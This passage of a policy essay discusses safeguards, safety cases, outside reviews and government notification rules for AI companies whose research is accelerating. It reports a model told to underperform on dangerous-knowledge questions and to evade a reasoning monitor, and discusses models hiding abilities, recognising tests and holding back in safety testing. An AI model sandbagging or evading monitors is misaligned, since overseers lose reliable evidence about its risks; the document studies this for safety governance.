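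Suppose AI halves the four months of software work and cuts the five months of trials and outside talks to three. The safeguard would then take five months and be ready a month early. If AI helps less than that, the company has to use a cruder filter or hold the model back.

A company could also test a filter before letting it block anyone, by running it in the background for a few weeks, recording what it would have refused, and asking biologists to check a sample. This would use some computing power but wouldn't interrupt anyone's work.

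The company should switch the safeguards on when it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, a rule that Anthropic and OpenAI have already used. Waiting for proof would be a mistake because models may be able to hide their abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes.

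In biology, the fast tests are close to saturated, so a company whose research accelerates may soon be unable to rule out the next level. Preparing now would then lead to nearly the same filters as raising safeguards in every domain at once, only a few months later and with fewer mistakes. For cyberattacks, where the tests are better, the two approaches could lead to different safeguards for much longer.

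Companies have to begin the slowest security work before they cross the research threshold. Isolated networks and secure data centres take years to build, and a company that waits until its research has doubled in speed will be running its most valuable models without them. An earlier, less demanding threshold, such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, would be a better point to start building them.

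## Requiring an affirmative safety case

After testing its models and strengthening its safeguards, a company still has to decide whether it has done enough. If it must make an affirmative safety case before going ahead, it has to show that the risk is acceptably low. Nobody else has to show that the risk is high, so doubt counts against the company. Anthropic had a rule like this at its research threshold until February 2026, though only for the risk from misaligned models.

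### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety case would work for an AI model. The case starts with a claim, for example that the model has less than a 1-in-10-million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. An argument breaks this into smaller claims and explains why the main claim follows from them. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. The case also states the assumptions the argument depends on, for example that certain filters are running.

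A test report contains only evidence, such as a model's score of 58% on a set of virology questions. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why a model with that score won't help anyone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's Risk Reports do contain arguments, but they differ from safety cases, which fail if they don't establish their claims. Anthropic can publish a Risk Report that rates a risk as high and still go ahead if it explains why the benefits justify the risk.

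A safety framework, by contrast, covers all of a company's models. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case should both justify the framework's thresholds and confirm that the company followed them.

### From nuclear power to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could obey every rule without looking for the dangers in its own plant. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators may now have to approve a safety case before granting a licence. Aviation also uses safety cases, and by 2014 three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in the same standard diagram format.

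Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are one step among many. AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. On this view, a company that starts writing its safety case when it crosses the research threshold has started late.

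There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective. Their paper was one of several in 2024 that helped bring the idea to AI. Another, *Affirmative safety*, proposed that regulators set the acceptable level of risk and developers prove that they stay below it. The proof would include evidence about the organisation, such as its security practices and its capacity to respond to emergencies.

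### A safety case for biological misuse

Suppose a company has crossed the research threshold and can no longer rule out that its newest model has reached the biological threshold. It has finished its new filters and wants to release the model. The top claim in its safety case is that, for the next three months, the model will add less than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

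The case below shortens and adapts the one for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025).

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the filters takes so long that few attackers would persist | Trials that time skilled testers as they try to get past the filters; expert estimates of attackers' persistence | The testers are at least as good as the attackers |
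| The safeguards cover every way of reaching the model | Logs from each product, contractor and internal tool; outside tests of weight security | Nobody has overlooked a route |
| The company will notice a failure and fix it within a month | Continuous bounties for jailbreaks; timed drills; a forecast of risk one month ahead | Progress doesn't outrun the forecast |

The safety case expires after three months. It expires sooner if the company starts using a substantially more capable model, if a jailbreak that defeats all the filters goes unfixed for a month, or if AI progress is faster than the company forecast. The company would therefore have to reassess biological risk if AI research sped up unexpectedly.

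The first supporting claim requires estimating how many attacks would succeed each year. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, two of them would keep going for 20 weeks, and 20 weeks with an unfiltered model gives each a 1% chance of success. That makes 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 successful attacks a year. The filters add 40 weeks of searching for jailbreaks, and only one person in 100 would persist for 60 weeks, so the figure falls to 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the same people would carry out 0.0004 successful attacks a year without any AI, the filtered model adds 0.0006, which is within the limit.

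The result depends heavily on guesses. If five people in 100 would persist instead of one, the model adds 0.0046 and the claim fails. Clymer and colleagues use smooth curves instead of these single figures, but still call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

Anthropic's experience shows how the second claim can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers were missing from the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its risk rating for known weapons. Testers attacking the public product could have missed the problem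 for all eleven months.

For the third claim, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. Attackers still needed time to do the work, so risk took three months to rise above the limit, and a one-month response was fast enough. If a stronger model let attackers work three times as fast, the company might have only about a month, leaving no margin for a one-month response.

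### How faster research shortens a safety case

Until the filters are ready, the company can only argue that its models are not capable enough to help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case and distinguishes it from a case that relies on safeguards.

An inability case for a single model holds up fairly well over time because the model doesn't change, although users may get more out of it with better prompts and tools. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of such improvements before a new case is due. But a company that keeps training stronger models and using them internally needs a case that covers those models too, and how long that case stays valid depends on the pace of progress.

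In the earlier example, the best model is 12 months of ordinary progress short of the biological threshold, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. Suppose the inability case includes a margin for testing errors and expires when the models come within three months of ordinary progress of the threshold:

months until expiry = (12 − 3) ÷ pace

An outside review also takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one that six people completed in three months, working about one day a week. The table assumes that a review of the same length starts today.

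| Pace of progress | Inability case expires | Validity left after the review | Wait until the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Month 9 | 6 months | None |
| 1.33 times | Month 6.75 | 3.75 months | 2.25 months |
| 2 times | Month 4.5 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 times | Month 3 | None | 6 months |

If the pace doubles, the case lasts half as long, but the useful part of that time shrinks by three-quarters because the review takes as long as before. The company also has no valid case of either kind from month 4.5 to month 9, because its newest models are too close to the threshold for an inability argument and the safeguard isn't finished.

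A review can quickly fall behind new models. METR began reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report on March 6 and delivered the final versions of its review on April 27. By then, Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

Barrett and colleagues see a deeper problem with inability cases, since developers are working to give their models many of the abilities that would invalidate such cases. Inability cases have already begun to break down in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several major developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make weapons.

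A case based on safeguards depends less directly on the pace of research. A better model doesn't automatically make a filter easier to get past, and a company can keep improving the filter. But someone has to build and test the filter before the case can rely on it, so a company that expects its inability case to expire in month 4.5 should already be working on the replacement.

### One case or several

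Separate safety cases for biology, cyberattack and misalignment are easier to manage than a single case, which would expire as soon as any part of it did. Specialists can review the domain they know, and the company can update its cyber case every few weeks without reopening slow biological trials.

However, separate cases can miss dangers that combine several risks. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's approach treated misuse and misalignment as separate categories and didn't cover a combination of the two, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Separate cases can also share an assumption that nobody checks. If the biological and cyber cases both assume that the weights are secure, a single theft invalidates both.

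Feakins and colleagues sketch a single safety case, with the top claim that a system won't lead to catastrophe and separate branches for weapons and for deceptive models. This structure suits the research threshold. In a 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic says automated research could amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so the pace of progress belongs in a part that every branch relies on, along with weight security and internal access. Each branch could have its own reviewers and expiry date. If the pace changed, the company would then have to check every branch but rewrite only those that no longer held.

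### What METR found in May 2026

Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research, in any field, was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion.

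Much of the problem was Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 staff. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

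Anthropic overlooked the chance of a dangerous acceleration before full automation. It also assumed, without giving an argument, that AI research is an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but it had not investigated it deeply and lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the assumption is wrong, a model could automate dangerous biological research before its developer reached the AI research threshold.

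METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on evidence available only after release: months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field.

### Other independent reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. But METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal a misaligned model, because a model might learn to recognise tests or hide bad motives without writing down its reasoning. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of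 its report.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They praised the case's clear structure and the company's decision to publish it, but couldn't tell whether Google had used it to make a decision. The case didn't define severe harm, or specify which teams would use the model and under what oversight. They found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

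*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside assessors mostly examine what models can do and pay much less attention to safeguards or a company's safety culture, and that companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to check the new version. Such assessments are poorly suited to a biological safety case that relies on filters. METR's May review didn't cover the Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its findings can't be used to judge the arguments in those sections.

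### Who judges the case, and what happens if it fails

Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer write the safety case, an independent third party review it, and the board or a regulator decide. At Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders decide, and no outside reviewer can stop them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but hadn't.

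A safety case that crosses domains will probably need more than one reviewer. METR understands AI research but had to leave biology aside, and biosecurity specialists may be unable to judge whether a company's progress has doubled. A panel could divide the work by branch, with someone responsible for the assumptions the branches share.

If the case fails, the company might have to delay the model, restrict its use, or just publish the reviewers' findings. Nuclear regulators can withhold a licence. Buhl and colleagues also describe a softer system for AI, in which companies must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot block a release. The regulator would gain experience before taking on stronger powers.

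Publishing findings alone offers little protection when a model is already in use. METR's findings on Opus 4.6 came out months after the model, too late to help much if it had been dangerous. But an automatic halt could hold back a model that isn't dangerous, since a failed case shows only that the company hasn't proved its model safe. Under a strict rule, the faults in Anthropic's survey could have held back a model that both Anthropic and METR considered very low risk.

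Restricted use is a reasonable default. The company could offer the model to vetted users while it fixed the safety case, and delay release entirely if reviewers found a specific route to catastrophe that the safeguards didn't cover. After the research threshold is crossed, the restrictions would also have to apply inside the company. Otherwise it could withhold the model from the public but keep using it to build stronger ones, which would make the missing argument about biological risk more urgent.

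### Companies that argue towards the answer they want

A company that hopes to release a model has an interest in concluding that the model is safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that exist mainly to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's reasoning and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

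Anthropic's survey shows that this can happen without dishonesty. The company followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger, so any changes were likely to make the results more reassuring.

One remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Google DeepMind's model was unsafe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases against parts of the argument that the safety case's conclusion depended on. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers well for getting past the safeguards and making sure the testers own no shares in the company. Review can also improve a case before publication. The first draft of METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

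However, reviewers need to be free to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, but it made no redactions and let METR say publicly that the review was under way. METR wants to limit this kind of control to removing sensitive information.

Bias would affect a risk report or a set of test results just as much. A safety case at least sets out each step, so a reviewer can find any that don't follow. METR could identify the unsupported inference from AI research to other fields because Anthropic had written it down.

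### Threats that nobody has listed

The example by Clymer and colleagues includes the claim that the model can raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route. The evidence for this is expert judgement. If the experts missed another route, the whole case can fail even if every test result is correct.

Google DeepMind's case had a similar weakness. The company argued that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In reply, Barrett and colleagues cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden the fault, but ordinary controls still failed to stop the update.

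The problem is worse after a company crosses the research threshold, because its next models may have abilities that nobody has studied, and no argument can rule out a danger that nobody has imagined. Safety engineers in other industries record leftover risk and make a named person responsible for accepting it. An AI company could do the same and limit its safety claim to the routes to harm it has examined.

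This objection is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof of safety. It also supports short expiry dates for safety cases and safeguards shared by all domains. Secure weights and monitoring can stop some attacks that nobody predicted, whereas a filter trained on known biological threats may miss them.

### When AI produces the evidence

By the time a company crosses the research threshold, AI may be running its tests, grading the results and drafting the safety case. AI already does some of this work well. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks did at least as well as human bounty hunters.

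Evidence from AI that a safeguard has failed deserves more trust than evidence from AI that a safeguard is sound. A person can run a reported jailbreak and see whether it works. But if an AI tests a filter for jailbreaks and reports none, the filter may be strong, or the AI may have missed something or held back.

Clymer and colleagues assumed in 2025 that a model would behave in tests as it does in real use, partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Developers can't assume that models lack this ability. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's case offered no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't held back on its tests. Clymer and colleagues also reasoned that a misaligned model probably wouldn't have goals that involved helping novices build weapons, and that argument still has some force.

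A company can make AI-produced evidence more reliable by hiding known flaws in a test version of its filters and checking whether the AI reports them. It can also have a different model repeat the AI's work, though models with similar training may share the same blind spots. People can also regrade a random sample of results. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the results are wrong, as long as the AI can't tell which ones they will check and they can recognise errors.

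In biology, that last condition is the hardest to meet, because even experts may need a laboratory to check whether an answer is right. The parts of the case that depend on such answers would still need human trials, so AI could speed up preparing a biological safety case much less than it speeds up the research that makes the case necessary.

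## Notifying governments

More tests, stronger safeguards and a safety case all concern the company's own models. A government can prepare things the company doesn't control, such as hospitals, medical stockpiles and the computers that run power grids. To do so in time, it has to know that stronger models are coming sooner than expected.

Notification means that a company tells a named authority, privately and by a deadline, that it has crossed a threshold or expects to. The company can keep working once it has sent the notice, whereas a permission requirement would make it wait for an answer. Publication, such as Anthropic's announcement in its share prospectus, reaches everyone, including rivals, so companies leave more out. Incident reporting starts only after something has gone wrong, so a doubling in the pace of research wouldn't trigger it.

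### What to put in a notice

If a government learned only that a company's research had doubled in speed, it couldn't tell whether anyone was in danger. The company in the earlier example could tell it much more. The internal-model and cyber entries below are invented to complete the example.

| Item | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Measured pace | About 2 times the old trend, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3; the method used; AI's estimated share of the increase |
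| Internal models | One unreleased model, stronger than any on sale, in daily use for research; a successor due in ten weeks |
| Distance to the biological threshold | 12 months of ordinary progress, or about 6 at the new pace |
| Distance to the next cyber threshold | 8 months of ordinary progress, or about 4 at the new pace |
| State of safeguards | Biological safeguard 9 months from completion; next cyber safeguards 3 months from completion |

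An official could see from these entries that the cyber safeguards are expected to be ready a month early and the biological safeguard three months late. The range matters too, because at its low end even the biological safeguard would be ready in time. The company can leave out how it sped up its research, because the official doesn't need to know.

Notifying governments quickly matters more than polishing the notice. If a company took 30 days to write its notice, its models would meanwhile improve as much as they ordinarily would in two months. It would be better to send a short notice within three days, a full account within a month, and an update whenever the estimates change substantially.

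The duty to notify should also start before a company is certain that the pace of progress has doubled. In August 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that its pace was just below double. If companies had to notify the government once they could no longer rule out a doubling, Anthropic's notice would have been due 88 days before it announced its finding. At about double the ordinary pace, 88 days brings nearly six months of ordinary progress.

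The recipient needs secure systems and quick access to specialists in AI, biology and cybersecurity. Even without power over the company, it could ask firms that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, warn hospitals, or bring forward repairs to government networks. It could also compare notices from several companies to see whether one was moving unusually fast or the whole field was. With legal powers, it could test the internal model or block its use.

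### California's SB 53

None of the four main laws on frontier AI requires a company to file a report just because a research threshold has been crossed. California's law comes close enough that a careful company might file one anyway.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful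 human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Faster research isn't on that list. If the company in the example found that its internal model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, it could send a reassuring summary that left out the pace of progress. But the law covers harm to which the "use" of a frontier model contributes, and doesn't require that model to be the one that later helps an attacker. It could therefore be read to cover using one model to build a more dangerous successor, though the law is unclear on this point.

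The summaries can also come too late. If the company crossed its AI research automation threshold the day after sending one, the next would not be due for three months. If progress had doubled in pace, its models would be halfway to the biological threshold by then.

Incident reports are due sooner, within 15 days of the developer discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But doubling the pace of research doesn't count as a critical safety incident, because these incidents involve actual harm, such as deaths from a stolen model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

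California may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government. The clause that allows this doesn't mention summaries of internal-use risk, which the law restricts to staff with a specific need to know. The law therefore has no express provision for sending these summaries to federal specialists, even though they are the documents most likely to mention a research speed-up.

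Separately from their company, staff responsible for safety incidents can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger. They might do so if the company stayed silent, but a rise in the pace of research might not count as a specific enough danger.

A more general provision is the most useful for a cross-domain trigger. It penalizes a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. The framework must also cover internal use, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the framework must explain why the company considers its precautions adequate before extensive internal use. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google wrote into its framework that it would notify a government within three days of crossing its research threshold, California could enforce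 that promise. The company could later remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of its original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run two reporting channels. One is for critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Those reports must state whether an incident was associated with internal use, according to IRMI's account of the law.

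A research speed-up doesn't fit that channel either, and the office would most likely learn of it through an assessment of internal use, as in California. New York's office does have the advantage that it can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could make a research threshold reportable without a new law.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the text the governor signed. It follows California on internal-use summaries and the definition of catastrophic risk, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors would see unredacted documents and check whether the company had complied with the law, including whether it had followed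 its own framework. If the company had promised a notice in that framework, an auditor could find out whether it had sent one.

The EU AI Act comes closer to a real notification requirement. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore start from a forecast, before anything has gone wrong. But the requirement depends on the computation used to train a single model, so a company could double its pace of progress through better algorithms without having to file another notice.

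Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's document for the code treats AI self-improvement as part of loss of control and also covers reporting on its models. European officials could learn of a research speed-up through a model report if the company decided that the speed-up undermined an earlier assessment.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline for incidents | Does crossing a research threshold trigger a report? |
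|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not by itself; possibly through the assessment of internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not by itself; probably the same route as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed version) | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not by itself; possibly through the assessment of internal use |
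| EU AI Act and code | European Commission, through its AI Office | Without undue delay | Not by itself; possibly through the assessment of systemic risk |

The three state laws also share a weakness that grows as research speeds up. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes twice that many operations today, and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, as in Anthropic's illustration. A company could then build a model with the same ability using fewer than 10^26 operations in about eight months, or in about four if algorithms improved twice as fast. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definition every year, but the legislature would have to act on them.

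### Proposals and promises in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They didn't ask for notices or mention biology in the statement, though Dawn Song, a research leader at Meta, raised AI-enabled cyberattacks in a personal comment. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved, and they could start with a notice.

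Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The first layer expressly covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which makes the accord broader than most of the year's proposals. However, the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements.

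Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic then showed lawmakers a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of a listed kind. The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattack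 and models that evade control, but not automated research. An evaluator who found that research had doubled in speed, with no immediate danger, would not have to report it under that rule.

Amodei's outline of November 30 goes further. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the models for biological, cyber and other dangers, and the government could block both releases and internal use. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that sensitive information should go to "independent evaluators and/or regulators". Because of the "or", a bill with that wording could leave the government uninformed.

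The outline also includes a speed limit that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and moved the training of its next model from November to January.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. A six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing, would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

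If the longer wait also delayed the biological threshold by two months, the safeguard in the example would still be a month late. The company could also keep selling the model during the wait, so the wait would do little about a customer who misuses it. The wait would be more useful to biology and cyber defence if it began with a notice to officials, who would then have 60 to 90 days to test the model before the company used it to help build the next one.

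On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

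Perplexity is also a poor guide to biological danger, because two models that predict text equally well may differ in how much they help with laboratory work. The proposal could still cover biological risks and cyberattacks if "adequate safeguards" included protections against both.

| Proposal | Would a government learn of a speed-up? | Effect on biological and cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Only if the tools it calls for include reporting | Indirect, through slower progress |
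| White House accord | Not under its reporting structure | Direct, through internal controls and audits |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Only if evaluators find an imminent listed danger | Direct, once the danger is imminent |
| Amodei's outline | Probably, if regulators receive the assessments | Direct, through mandatory tests |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Only if the companies' agreement provides for it | Indirect, unless the required safeguards cover both |

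Amodei's outline would do the most to address biology and cyberattack risks, but it needs an act of Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may cooperate. In the meantime, companies could start sending notices voluntarily.

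### Leaks and help for rivals

Anyone who read a notice would learn which company has the strongest unreleased model and how soon a better one is due. Spies would want that information, and a rival that learned it might speed up its own development.

California's lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The Assembly's committee analysis lists risk assessments of internal models among the items that amendments removed from public disclosure. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the state confidentially, and California exempts the summaries from its public records law. Private notices can therefore include more detail than public reports, as long as the agency protects them.

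To limit the damage from a leak, companies should leave any list of unrepaired security weaknesses out of the notice, because it would be very useful to a thief. Officials could inspect that list at the company. The notice can include the pace, the distance to each threshold and the completion date of each safeguard, which are of limited use to a thief.

### Agencies without staff or powers

In California, notices go to an emergency office, and in New York they go to an office inside a financial regulator. Neither office was set up to judge whether a benchmark trend has doubled or whether a virology test is still informative, so a technical notice could go unread while the models improve.

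A standard form with numbers and dates would help, since an emergency planner can understand that the threshold is six months away and the safeguard nine without knowing how the model was trained. Money is easier to find than experts. New York will fund its office through fees on developers, and Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay independent evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

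The lack of powers is harder to fix. SB 53 lets California fine a company for not reporting, but it doesn't let the state halt a model that the company has reported honestly. Lifland supports giving the government that power, though he expects its judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. An agency that can't stop a model can still warn hospitals and network operators. Such warnings matter more in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

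### Advantage to the largest companies

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that such warnings can look like a business strategy to sceptics. An earlier Anthropic proposal to pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. A company could also use a formal notice to the government this way, as official-looking evidence that it is ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its favour.

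A company that already measures its progress and tests its models could fill in the form in a few days, so cost is a weak argument against a notice. Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators cost much more and could favour companies that can afford them. Keeping the notice confidential would make it less useful to the company as advertising.

The state laws require summaries of internal use only from companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This spares smaller companies most of the burden, but revenue is a poor test for research automation. A start-up with billions in investment and no product could double the pace of its research without having to send California a summary. Whether a company must give notice should depend on how much computing power it uses for research or how capable its best model is, regardless of revenue.

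### Notice without consequence

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". This is the most serious problem with notification as a response to faster research. A company could send a perfect notice and the agency could file it, but the biological safeguard would still be three months late. The company might then cite the notice as proof that it had acted responsibly.

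The law could specify in advance what the recipient of a notice must do. The recipient might have to pass the notice to biosecurity and cyber agencies within a day, ask the company about any gap between a threshold and its safeguard within a week, and decide within a month whether to test the model. An unclosed gap could lead automatically to limits on release. The notice would then be the first step of a cross-domain trigger, and the government would make sure the other steps followed.

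Even a notice with no automatic consequences would help lawmakers choose better rules later. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how it would work, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless this is clarified. A year of comparable notices would show how fast companies are advancing and whether their models' biological capabilities are keeping up, both of which anyone setting a limit on the pace of AI development would need to know.

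### One recipient or several

A company may soon report to three states and the EU, each with its own form and deadlines. Every extra recipient is another place a secret could leak, and none of the states has the federal government's intelligence on foreign hackers or weapons programmes. A single federal office could compare all the companies and use classified information.

But a single office might fail to act because it is short of staff or answers to an administration that prefers companies to regulate themselves. A state office that received the same notice could press for action or alert the state's hospitals.

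The best arrangement would be for companies to file one form with one federal recipient, which would have to send the relevant parts to specialist agencies and state offices. California already lets a company satisfy its incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal law that the state has approved. That provision doesn't cover the quarterly summaries, so states would have to extend it. The state channels are worth keeping until Congress creates a federal reporting duty.

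Anthropic's position on this has been mixed. Its October draft would have overridden some state laws. But in a November essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. For notices, this would mean that California could ask for more than a weak federal form requires.

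### Telling other countries

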